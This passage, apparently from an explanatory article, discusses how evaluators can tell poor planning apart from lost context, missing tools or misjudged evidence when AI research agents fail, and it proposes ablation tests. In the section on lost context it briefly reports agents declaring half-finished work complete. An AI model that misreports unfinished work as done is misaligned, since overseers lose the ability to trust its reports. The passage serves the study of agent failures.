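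Equal results in all three groups would suggest that the written plan had little effect. If the agents without a plan do worse, the plan was useful, perhaps only as a reminder. If the agents with the substitute plan follow it even where the log shows a step has already failed, they are obeying it without judging it. Neither AiScientist's experiment with its shared files nor the memory-erasure experiment on AutoLab removed only the plan.

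An agent that loses its written plan may immediately write another, which would make the loss look harmless. But the speed and quality of the new plan would still be informative. An agent that reconstructs a similar plan from the program and the log understands the state of its work, whereas one that goes back to the first steps of a standard recipe probably relied on the written plan.

### When an agent fails for other reasons

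Evaluators can just as easily blame poor planning for a failure that had another cause, because an agent that plans well from bad estimates can make the same choices as one that plans badly. In the shadow evaluation on TabPFN, the agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours after weak tests. If it believed that none of them could work, giving up the search was consistent with that belief, and its mistake was in how it judged the evidence.

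METR's November update includes tasks that depend heavily on judgement. In one, Newsroom America reports, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing an evaluation takes some planning, but also a sense of what METR doesn't already know and would want to measure. Grading an argument takes hardly any planning, so poor planning can't explain why the models did worse at it.

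Lost context can also look like poor planning. Chen and colleagues list three common failures on long tasks: losing track of an earlier decision, declaring half-finished work complete, and drifting away from the goal. All three could come from poor planning, but losing track of a decision or drifting from the goal could equally be a memory failure. Missing tools can cause the same confusion. An agent without a profiler, a tool that shows which lines of code take the most time, may spend hours optimising the wrong part of a program.

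Researchers can narrow down the cause by supplying one missing thing at a time and repeating the run.

| What the researchers supply | What a large improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| A correct plan | The agent had trouble deciding what to do |
| A complete record of decisions and results | The agent had lost information |
| Better tools or a faster server | The agent couldn't carry out or measure its work properly |
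| An expert's opinion of each intermediate result | The agent misjudged the evidence |

ResearchGym ran a small version of this test by giving the agent a hint about each withheld method. The hint contained only the method's main idea, not a plan, so the agent may still have failed because it couldn't work out the steps.

These tests can miss a cause when an agent has several problems at once. If an agent lacks both a good plan and the notes it needs to follow one, supplying either alone may change nothing, and researchers might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. They would also need to test supplying both together. An expert's opinions can also give away the plan. If the expert says one approach looks far more promising than another, that effectively tells the agent what to do next. The expert should therefore comment only on whether a result is reliable and let the agent choose the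 next experiment.
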